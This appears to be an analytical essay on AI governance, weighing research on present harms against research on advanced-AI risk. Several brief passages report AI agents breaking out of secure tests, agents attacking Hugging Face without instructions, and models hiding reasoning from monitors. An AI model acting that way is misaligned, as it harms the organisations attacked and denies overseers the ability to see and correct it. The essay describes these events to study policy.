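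Brennan and colleagues want to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. They think it is too narrow to ask whether a given application is good or bad, and they have little patience for moral puzzles about "hypothetical worlds". Their evidence of harm comes from more than a decade of automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice, and from newer practices such as surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set a different price for each customer. People subject to these systems often can't see them, opt out of them or contest their decisions.

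Their remedies follow from this diagnosis. They see organised labour as the clearest route to protection, because workers can sometimes force an employer to change how it uses AI. They also support antitrust cases and a "zero trust" policy that would clearly prohibit the most harmful uses and would not rely on companies to evaluate themselves.

Only part of Brennan and colleagues' case holds whether or not the technology works well, although they say the whole case does. They wrote that AI often fails at basic tasks in real settings, that false statements by language models are an intractable problem, and that no profitable uses were even on the horizon. These are claims about capability and markets, some of them forecasts, and better models weaken them. Their argument about power gets stronger as AI improves, because whoever owns a system that can do more of an economy's work has more leverage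 over workers and governments. The extreme case is the entrenched authoritarian rule that Dafoe worried about in 2018.

### The objection to AGI as a basis for policy

*The AGI Mythology*, a separate chapter of the AI Now Institute's 2025 report, criticizes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim.

Climate policy is one example. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that because people are bad at coordinating to solve climate change, AGI has the best chance of solving it. Earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to show how the fix would work, but promoters of AGI do not. Their argument also leaves out the political part of the problem, such as housing climate refugees.

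The institute argues that talk of AGI also gives governments an excuse to leave current AI alone, on the grounds that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. It says such talk keeps investors paying for ever larger computing projects and reduces nurses who want a say in how a hospital uses AI to bystanders to a great transformation, although they know more about patient care than the engineers do. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna suggests asking anyone who invokes AGI which social or political problems they want to hide.

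Some of the chapter has dated. In 2025 the institute cited scholars who held that large models only remix what people have already made, a claim that is hard to maintain now that AI has produced new mathematical proofs. But the objection to AGI as a policy frame does not depend on the technology failing. If a minister puts off regulating automated dismissals because AGI will soon change everything, workers dismissed in the meantime go unprotected even if the minister is right.

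The evidence that AGI talk changes policy is weaker. Much of it consists of statements by executives and officials, which show that people use the argument but not how often it affects decisions. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* gives a more concrete example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strictest requirements on developers of large models above certain thresholds of training compute.

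The institute also claims that warnings of existential risk strengthen the industry, by making its products look all-powerful and feeding an arms race with China. The events of 2026 fit this less well. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a columnist who rejects the warnings complains that politicians have "fallen over each other" to propose laws restraining AI research. (Whether such warnings also take attention away from present harms is a separate question, which other researchers have tested.)

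### From a harm to a remedy: automated benefit decisions

Tallberg and colleagues give two examples of public systems that went badly wrong. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly required families to repay child benefits, which pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty and led the government to resign. Australia's government had to rescind 400,000 welfare debts wrongly issued under a scheme known as Robodebt.

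Robodebt's central error was to take a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would make it seem that they had earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight on benefits, and so owed money, although they earned nothing in that period. The agency then left it to recipients to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

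Tallberg and colleagues designed their normative framework for global rules, but it works on a national scheme too. Applied to Robodebt, it produces research questions like these:

| | Procedure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Did the scheme treat people with irregular earnings as fairly as people with steady ones? | Who bore the cost of the errors, and who compensated them? |
| Democracy | Did benefit recipients have any say before the agency adopted it? | Which officials had to answer for it afterwards? |

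Each question suggests a remedy. An agency could check actual fortnightly earnings before it demands money, carry the burden of proof itself, consult recipients before it automates a decision, and name an official with the power to cancel a debt. The empirical half of the agenda is to find out which of these rules already exist, in which countries, and who opposed them.

The Office of Senator Markey's *AI Accountability Agenda* describes a similar case in employment. In 2021, a 63-year-old American delivery driver and army veteran learned from an automated email that an algorithm had judged his performance and that he had lost his job. When he appealed, he received automated replies. Markey's proposed No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying primarily on automated systems for such decisions.

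Robodebt shows why capability can be the wrong thing to measure. Its averaging was simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, and the damage came from the government's power to demand money and the difficulty of contesting the demand. A much more capable system in the same position could do the same damage.

A more capable system would make one of the remedies harder, though, because a right to human review is useful only to the extent that the reviewer can disagree with the system. An official can check an average with a calculator. But the Indian Express opinion column *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* warns that people who can't understand a system's reasoning, or can't intervene quickly enough, may remain legally responsible while having very little control.

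### How good are the reasons for starting here?

Researchers can document harms from deployed AI and check one another's work. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* points to rigorous published studies of such harms and to proposed solutions, and argues that the unknowns grow too quickly for plans based on distant forecasts to be practical. These forecasts vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites nine forecasters who put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent. A study of 89 superforecasters and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38 percent. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who works on AI ethics, concludes that predictions vary so much "because we are clueless". The different dates and outcomes explain part of the gap, but she is probably right that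 most of it comes from ignorance.

Documentation has gaps because, as Brennan and colleagues point out, many of these tools are invisible to the people they are used to judge. Someone who never learns that software rejected their application can't complain about it. The best-known cases may be the ones that grew large enough to become scandals.

A second reason to begin with AI already in use is that researchers can listen to the people it affects. Véliz objects that the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, which is true of benefit claimants and of everyone exposed to a frontier laboratory's mistakes. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of the laboratories and of national governments, to address the second case. The public can therefore participate in governing frontier AI too,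 but assembly members would depend on experts to tell them what the risks are before saying which they would accept, whereas benefit claimants can tell researchers what happened to them.

Institutions can also be held to account now. A Dutch government fell, and an American court ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. The results can still disappoint. In September 2025 the judge in the search case declined to make Google sell Chrome, one of the remedies Brennan and colleagues had welcomed as bold.

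The most interesting reason is that rules written for today's companies will also bind future ones. A law that gives dismissed workers a right to appeal to a person applies whether the employer uses a scoring formula or a superintelligence. Competition law and liability law likewise apply to firms, whatever their products can do. Rules about a particular technique become outdated much faster. In a statement published by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, and other groups warned Congress that protections in a static federal framework would "swiftly become obsolete". AI Now signed a similar letter, published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, opposing a bill that would override state AI laws. The signatories wanted a federal minimum that states could build on.

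Even durable rules may miss AI that a company never sells. Most of the protections in these agendas apply when someone uses a system on a worker, a customer or a citizen. A laboratory that uses its best model only to build the next one has no customers who could sue over that model, at least until something goes wrong.

### Harms that nobody can wait to observe

The strongest reply to these researchers is that some harms have to be prevented before anyone has seen them. Basu's *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* borrows Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that gets a friendly pat from the farmer every morning until the day he wrings its neck. The chicken had plenty of evidence, but all of it came from mornings when nothing bad happened. Similarly, a record of harms from deployed AI can't include a catastrophe that nobody would survive.

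Basu, an economist, thinks people are better placed than the chicken because they can change course. Part of his remedy is to curb the concentration of wealth in large technology companies, as AI Now would.

Some people who doubt the forecasts deny that the catastrophe is likely. Michael Vermeer of RAND, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they all rest on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. He and his colleagues studied three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They found that each would require human action and face significant constraints, but that the threat "cannot be ruled out". These findings are somewhat reassuring, but even a small probability of extinction could justify a lot of precaution.

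Research that starts from current AI can still support acting before anyone is injured. Drug regulators require evidence of safety before a company can sell a medicine, and they don't need to forecast the future of pharmacology to do so. The AI Now Institute's 2024 report *Lessons from the FDA for AI* considers this model for AI. A column in The Indian Express similarly argues that one can reject the prediction of extinction and still accept the precaution. It recommends three questions that apply to existing systems: whether outsiders can evaluate a system, whether they can detect failures before these spread, and whether a person can actually stop it.

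This answer covers many cases, but it depends on the danger showing up in the tests. Mills reported that some internal models hide their reasoning from monitors, and such behaviour could make a test misleading. Evaluators would also have to think of a failure before they could test for it, which requires some of the speculation about future systems that these researchers distrust.

### Responses to the capabilities of 2026

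Most of these writers did not change their starting point after the warnings from company leaders in September 2026. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) responded to the warnings by asking what AI is doing to people and their rights now. They object to treating risk as an objective property of a model because people choose which risks to name and measure, and because describing the problem in technical terms favours technical solutions over compensation and accountability.

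Staff at the AI Now Institute have treated the year's escapes and cyberattacks as failures by companies. According to the institute's summaries of its press coverage, its researcher Boyan Milanov told *The New York Times* in October that the companies were responsible for failing to implement standard cybersecurity protocols. In *WIRED* in November, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointed to the established field of risk assessment. This view places responsibility on companies, which a court or regulator can act against. Capability still matters, because a model that can't break into other computers needs much less containment than one that can.

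Others had already given more attention to future systems. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* accepted that long-term risks are serious but rejected AGI as the sole focus, arguing that highly capable models already needed urgent governance. A year later, in The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat*, a group of long-standing social-justice activists went further. They described AI agents breaking out of secure tests and argued that nobody can dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while companies treat it as a business plan.

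The activists in The Progressive want a moratorium on new computing capacity for training the largest frontier models until there are enforceable standards for safety, transparency and environmental protection. AI Now had already come to oppose the spread of data centres, starting from different concerns. In April 2026 it published a guide to state and local policies against them, and in October, at an assembly it co-hosted, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of the state's data-centre moratorium. People who fear superintelligence and people who object to a local data centre's use of power and water can both support refusing it a permit, but a safety standard that satisfied the first group might not address the second group's objections.

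## The 2020 case against dividing research into near-term and long-term

A few years earlier, most researchers would have divided these opponents of data centres into those concerned with "near-term" AI, who objected to harms from existing systems, and those concerned with "long-term" AI, who feared superintelligence. In 2020 Carina Prunkl, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argued that these two terms mix up four different questions, and that researchers who rely on them risk overlooking important subjects.

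### Presentists and futurists

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the camps "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists say attention should go to AI that exists or soon will, while futurists say it should go to AI that could radically transform the world. Some people believe both, so the two conflict only when somebody has to choose what to work on.

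Baum found mixed motives in each camp. Some futurists want to build a machine with general intelligence, which was the original ambition of AI research. Others start from ethics. If all lives count equally, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now, then the effects that last longest matter most. Baum finds it ironic that this reasoning leads futurists to neglect racial bias in prison sentencing, since opposition to that bias rests on the same principle of equality. Many presentists are engineers with no particular interest in social issues. They avoid talk of human-level AI because it is untestable and because failed early predictions of it embarrassed the field.

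Baum therefore proposed a different division, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Presentist and futurist societalists could then work together. For example, they could encourage computer scientists to care about the effects of their work, starting with discrimination because people are more easily interested in problems they can see. But this division would do little to separate the opposing sides in the disputes of 2026, because the heads of the leading AI companies and their fiercest critics all say that they want AI to benefit society.

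In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers", one working on immediate or imminent challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other on less certain concerns such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They thought it was a mistake to see these concerns as disconnected. Policies and collaborations that begin now could affect outcomes much later, and people who study present problems could learn from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

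### What "near-term" and "long-term" meant

Baum, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to bring the two sides together, but they still described them as near-term and long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions of the two terms and found that writers often used a different test for each.

A 2017 careers guide by Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced. The first definition depends on timing and the second on AI's capability, so an issue can fit both or neither. Fraud with AI-generated voices fits both, since it happens today and better models will probably make it worse. If doctors who rely on today's diagnostic software slowly lost their own skill, and nobody noticed for 20 years, that problem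 would fit neither.

Other writers used different criteria for what counts as long-term. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh associated the long term with uncertainty, and a group led by Edward Parson associated it with existential risk. A White House report referred to the "long-term concerns" of AGI, as if AGI were long-term by definition.

Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that each term had come to stand for a cluster of properties. "Near-term" suggested current systems with immediate and fairly well-understood effects, at any scale. "Long-term" suggested much more advanced systems, far in the future, with severe and lasting effects. These properties often go together, but people who see either term are likely to assume the whole cluster.

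They separated four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** does the research concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it consider effects of every size or give priority to very large ones?

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a spectrum. Capabilities and impacts both concern time, so "near-term" could refer to either. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as motives for choosing a problem. A researcher may choose one because the evidence is good or because the stakes are high, as Dafoe did in 2018. These motives conflict because most of the worst possible harms have never been observed. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension may be a central cause of the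 divide.

What people choose to work on also depends on their moral beliefs and on how quickly they expect AI to progress. Someone who thinks the worst-off people should come first will probably work on fairness, whatever they think about speculative risks. Someone who expects sudden progress will want to prepare for it now, while someone who expects slow progress will think there is time to solve today's problems first.

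### The lasting effects of present systems

Prunkl and Whittlestone drew a plot with capabilities on the horizontal axis and impacts on the vertical axis. They put the AI Now Institute in the bottom left corner, for its work on current systems and immediate effects. They put GovAI along the top, because its work concerned distant effects but ranged from current to very advanced AI. Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence covered a much wider area of the plot.

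GovAI's position is surprising, since Dafoe had defined the field by the capabilities of the AI it studied. Prunkl and Whittlestone evidently thought GovAI's projects were more alike in how far ahead their effects reached. Dafoe's follow-up post, published seven months later, supports their reading, because in it he told people worried about the long-term future to study mundane AI as well.

Prunkl and Whittlestone used AI Now's 2018 report to place it on their chart, but the institute has since focused on the concentration of power in a few companies, which could last for generations. Its work would now belong further up the left-hand side, where it would overlap with some of GovAI's.

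The old division most obscured the long-term effects of current or slightly better AI, which are in the upper left of the plot. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their research there because others had neglected it. They asked whether unjust decisions by existing algorithms could make inequality irreversible, and how systems that need a lot of data might change what people expect of privacy. These are good questions, but the paper does not explain how such effects would persist, so a reader who worries about the next thousand years could reasonably doubt that a biased algorithm from 2020 will matter much.

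*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) defines long-term impacts as those that many future generations would feel, and suggests looking about 100 years ahead. AI could have such impacts by changing the chance of a global catastrophe or human extinction. It could also "lock in" some feature of the world for a very long time, or bring about a lasting change, such as the end of all disease.

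Several of Clarke and Whittlestone's examples don't require superintelligence. Automated border patrols might fire on each other by accident and draw two countries into a war. They also share Dafoe's worry that AI could expose hidden nuclear weapons. They mention a harm AI already causes, the use of face recognition to watch Uighurs and other minorities in China, and they list a lasting totalitarian regime among the things AI might lock in. If surveillance helps a government survive every challenge, a technology from the 2010s could have effects for centuries.

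Dividing research into near-term and long-term also left out the years in between. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted more research on what the following five to ten years might look like. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead. It argues that near-term research tends to react to publicised mistakes, such as racial bias in algorithms that inform parole decisions, while research on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide anyone's choices. The underlying problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can't easily predict a technology's effects while it is new, and can't easily change them once they are obvious. Looking 5 to 15 years ahead might avoid both difficulties, although a forecast for year 15 could be almost as speculative as the long-term forecasts it was meant to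 replace.

### Etzioni's survey

Prunkl and Whittlestone's best example of the confusion is an exchange from 2016. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article arguing that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat to humanity. His main evidence was a survey of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are honoured for long and significant careers in the field.

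According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the association sent 193 fellows one question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted most respondents as unworried.

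In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016) objected that Etzioni had answered an argument nobody had made. They pointed out that Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close. Russell himself had answered Etzioni's survey with "more than 25 years" but was very worried. Etzioni had not asked the fellows about danger. Bostrom had asked some of the most cited AI researchers about it, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

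In terms of the four dimensions, Etzioni's evidence was about when certain capabilities would arrive, while Bostrom's argument was about how extreme the consequences could be and why people should prepare well in advance. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in 2016. If Etzioni had argued that early work would achieve nothing, Bostrom would have had to answer him.

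Dates still matter. People can wait to prepare for a danger 50 years away if preparation takes ten years, but they have to start soon if it takes 45. As Russell writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, "a long-term risk can still be cause for immediate concern". Etzioni's survey provided an estimate of when superintelligence would arrive, but nobody had a reliable estimate of how long preparation would take.

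The survey's ten-year period ended in March 2026. The fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive by then, at least by Bostrom's demanding definition, but it now seems less remote. In November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". Anyone who still holds to "more than 25 years" is predicting that it will not come before 2041.

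### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who worked on AI at Google and then at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known argument against working on the risks of advanced AI now. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation might be a serious problem there in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison in 2016. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng had no objection to committees on killer robots but did not want to be on one. Ng expected job losses within a couple of years and wanted governments to prepare for them, perhaps by paying people to study.

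The comparison implies that the danger is extremely distant and that nobody can do useful work on it yet.

The claim that dangerous AI is far off has not held up. Ng thought it might be hundreds or thousands of years away and saw no realistic path to it from the software of the time. About a decade later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though no one had assigned them that task. The attack fell far short of an attempt to wipe out humanity, but it was the kind of misbehaviour that Ng had thought too remote to study.

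He now uses different arguments. In September 2026, NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* quoted him dismissing fears of extinction in the words of its title, though he accepted that AI's cybersecurity capabilities carry risks. A month later, in NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he said that companies exaggerate the danger to get publicity, impress investors and persuade governments to restrict free models that compete with theirs. He called the Hugging Face attack a set of engineering problems and said that AI is in the middle of the same process as aviation, where engineers kept finding and fixing faults until aircraft were fairly safe.

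If engineers are in the middle of that process, they can do useful work on AI that doesn't follow its instructions. So Ng has, in effect, given up the second claim too, at least for systems like today's. He could still say that research on superintelligence is a waste of time, but only if none of the work on today's agents would help control more capable ones.

His aviation comparison also has a problem, since nobody could learn from an AI failure that killed everyone. Ng answers that such a failure won't happen, because "technology just doesn't work that way". This requires extinction to be practically impossible, a much stronger claim than his 2016 one about Mars, which only required it to be far away.

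### Four issues of 2026

The four dimensions are easiest to test on particular cases. The placements below are rough, and people with different views about AI would place some of the cases differently.

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that unfairly rejects job applicants | Current | Immediate, though a lost job can affect a whole career | Fairly high | Moderate for each person, large in total |
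| Face recognition that helps a government suppress opposition | Current | Immediate, and possibly lasting for generations | High for the surveillance, low for its effect on how long the regime lasts | Severe, and extreme if nobody can ever remove the regime |
| AI agents that hack other organisations without instructions | Current, but the danger grows with capability | Immediate | High that it happens, low on how bad it could get | Limited so far, possibly very severe |
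| AI that fully automates AI research | More advanced than released systems | Possibly within a few years, and lasting | Low | Possibly extreme |

Under the old division, face recognition, biased hiring software and AI agents breaking out are near-term issues because they are already happening, while the automation of AI research is long-term. But a researcher who cares most about permanent harm would group face recognition with automated AI research. One who wants good evidence to work from could study biased hiring software or the incidents in which agents have broken out.

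The table also shows that one issue may need more than one entry under certainty. Researchers can document surveillance in detail without knowing whether it will keep a government in power for another century. They would have to say which part of a risk they mean before arguing about whether that part is speculative.

### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

Prunkl and Whittlestone mainly recommended clearer communication. They wanted researchers to specify whether "long-term" refers to capabilities or impacts, state their assumptions, and try to understand why others have different priorities. They praised Dafoe for openly stating his focus on extreme risks, but thought he could have explained it more fully. This advice would have helped Etzioni and Bostrom, but it helps less when two groups understand each other and still disagree.

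In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that such groups use incompletely theorized agreements, an idea from legal theory. People reach one when they support the same decision for different reasons and leave the deeper question open. For example, a judge who believes in deterrence and one who believes in retribution can agree on a sentence without settling what punishment is for.

In AI, for example, human-rights campaigners may want to ban autonomous weapons because the weapons could kill civilians. Clarke and Whittlestone find it hard to imagine how these weapons would lead directly to a global catastrophe, but they think regulating them successfully would be valuable practice for governing advanced AI. People persuaded by either reason could support the same treaty.

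The two groups can agree on a measure for different reasons only if both sets of reasons support it in a form specific enough to write down, and neither group sees it as a serious setback to its own aims. Support for "responsible AI" does not meet the first condition, because the groups would want different rules once drafting began. A requirement for independent audits comes closer, but the groups would still have to agree on what the auditors test.

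An article in Lawfare takes an optimistic view of how often the conditions hold. It argues that regulators need to oversee AI at every stage, from design and training to deployment and later changes, and that many measures that would reduce present harms are also important first steps towards regulating advanced systems. This overlap is plausible for audits and incident reporting, but less plausible for measures aimed only at current AI or only at advanced AI, such as a right to appeal against an automated dismissal or a limit on the largest training runs.

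Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle, may be only a stopgap, and can rest on principles too vague to settle a hard case. The coalition against data centres, for instance, could break up if a company offered to build its own solar plant and recycle all its water, because that would satisfy only some of the opponents. An agreement can still be worth having if it produces a law before it falls apart, since a law can outlast the coalition that passed it.

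### The risk matrix and its limits

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggested that the two sides borrow the methods companies use to manage risk. They were responding to the angry reception of two public warnings that year, including a call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

Sætra and Danaher's main tool is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. They tentatively rate runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in impact. They also rate the environmental effects of data centres as very likely, but suggest that the impact could be medium or low compared with that of industries such as construction.

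Two principles then guide the response. The effort spent on a risk should be in proportion to its size, and the responses to different risks should fit together. A chemical company, for example, has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its whole business model may fail. No competent board would treat these as rival theories of what the company should worry about. Managers can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it, so they can take a warning seriously without always acting on it. (Sætra and Danaher note that transferring a risk is a nice option for a corporation but not for society.)

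To fill in the matrix, people have to state their assumptions, which is also what Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted. But they have to supply the numbers themselves, and forecasts of catastrophe vary so widely that the two groups would probably put runaway AI in different rows. The matrix also doesn't show how good the evidence is. A 1 percent chance based on thousands of past cases goes in the same box as a 1 percent chance based on someone's intuition, although a government might sensibly respond to the first with insurance and to the second with more research.

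Some critics would refuse to fill in the matrix at all. Sætra and Danaher distinguish between evaluating a particular risk and the politics of risk, which includes who decides which risks are discussed and whose interests the discussion serves. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has linked their ideas to eugenics. For someone who holds such views, agreeing on a matrix would concede too much by treating existential risk as a legitimate entry. Sætra and Danaher accept that their method is unlikely to persuade these critics, though they see a slim chance of a temporary truce to pursue shared aims such as algorithm audits.

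### When current and advanced AI converge

All these proposals date from a time when most people could tell current AI from advanced AI. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström proposed dropping the terms "near-term" and "long-term". He recalls that as late as 2021, forecasts usually put the decisive breakthrough in AI decades away. A leading analysis from 2020 gave a median estimate of about 30 years. By 2024, many forecasts were under ten years. He argued that it was confusing to call something "long-term" if many leading experts thought it might happen within the decade.

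Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme fits the field after this change better than the terms it was meant to replace, "near-term" and "long-term", but parts of it need revision. Researchers now differ less along its capabilities dimension than they did. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers who study deployed systems and researchers who worry about loss of control had the same incident to explain.

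A different problem with the impacts dimension is that it doesn't distinguish between when an effect begins and how long it lasts. In 2020 this hardly mattered, since most people who worried about permanent effects expected them to begin far in the future. But if AI caused human extinction in 2030, the effect would begin soon and last forever, so it could go at either the bottom or the top of the plot. Clarke and Whittlestone's definition solves this because it depends on whether the effect would reach many future generations, whenever it begins.

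Much of the disagreement is now about certainty. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to NDTV Profit. Ng thinks the idea is ridiculous. They disagree about how likely extinction is and whether anyone has good grounds for a number, not about which decade to study or whether extinction would be bad.

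Even a repaired scheme would leave out the question of who should be in charge. Two people could give the same answers on all four dimensions and still disagree about whether to let AI companies design their own safeguards. One might want outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, as Amodei proposed, while the other might want a regulator that could close the laboratories down. Prunkl and Whittlestone recognised that deeper values shape research priorities, but they wrote mostly about duties to future people and to the worst off. By 2026, trust in the companies had become at least as important a source of disagreement.

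## Does work on future AI draw attention from present harms?

Mistrust of AI companies was also part of a public dispute in 2023, when critics accused people who warned about future AI of distracting from the harm existing systems were already causing. The accusation covers public concern, money and policy, and research. Researchers have since tested it fairly well for public concern. The evidence on money and policy is limited, and most of the evidence on research concerns a different question.

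### The exchange of 2023

The dispute began in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, including Bengio, Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

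The letter covered present as well as future concerns. The signatories asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them. They wanted watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits and legal liability for harm that AI causes. In support, they cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Bender, Gebru and others, known as "Stochastic Parrots".

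Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors replied nine days after the date on the letter, through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with the letter about watermarks and that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points, and that it was dangerous "to distract ourselves" with a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse. They complained that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists, gig workers and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbots' output.

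The claim that "Pause Giant AI Experiments" addressed none of the present harms goes too far, because the open letter raised the problem of propaganda and called for liability for harm caused by AI. But it did not mention traumatised data workers or the artists whose work was used in training. A pause on training larger models would have done little for either group, since GPT-4 would have stayed on sale.

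In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", said the letter left unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also thought its priorities served supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors include the Musk Foundation. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

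The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. Its single sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The centre kept the statement short to make the most severe risks easier to talk about, so it leaves out present harms. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre says it is crucial to address the harms people already feel.

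*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published on fast.ai the next day, argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It also argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This is a fair challenge to the company heads, but less of a problem for the other signatories, who could answer, as Russell had answered Etzioni, that a distant danger may still need attention now.

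In June, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and argued, as AI Now later did, that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024), a philosopher who had signed the pause letter, quotes these passages and calls the editorial little short of reckless. He applies the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. *Nature*'s editors could not have been nearly sure enough that the risk from AI was below that limit.

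Price's rule is a good reason for somebody to keep watching a possible catastrophe, but it doesn't determine how many people should watch it or how much money they should get. A critic could accept the rule and still think that too many people and too much money are devoted to extinction. Price's answer is that people should care about present and future risks together, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argued for talking about both. However, it is harder to divide a budget between the two than to be concerned about both.

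### Three claims in one word

The "distraction argument", as Roytburg and Miller summarise it, is that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes talent, funding and attention away from harms that fall mainly on marginalised people, who then have to wait for fair treatment. But these resources work differently, since a person can worry about two things at once but a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. The table sets out what each version of the claim requires.

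| Claim about | What would have to be true | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs | Experiments in which some people hear the warnings and others don't |
| Money and policy | Funders and governments do less about present harms than they would have done without the warnings | Grants, laws and official programmes, compared with a good estimate of what would have happened otherwise |
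| Research | People who would have studied present harms study future AI instead | Researchers' careers and topics over time |

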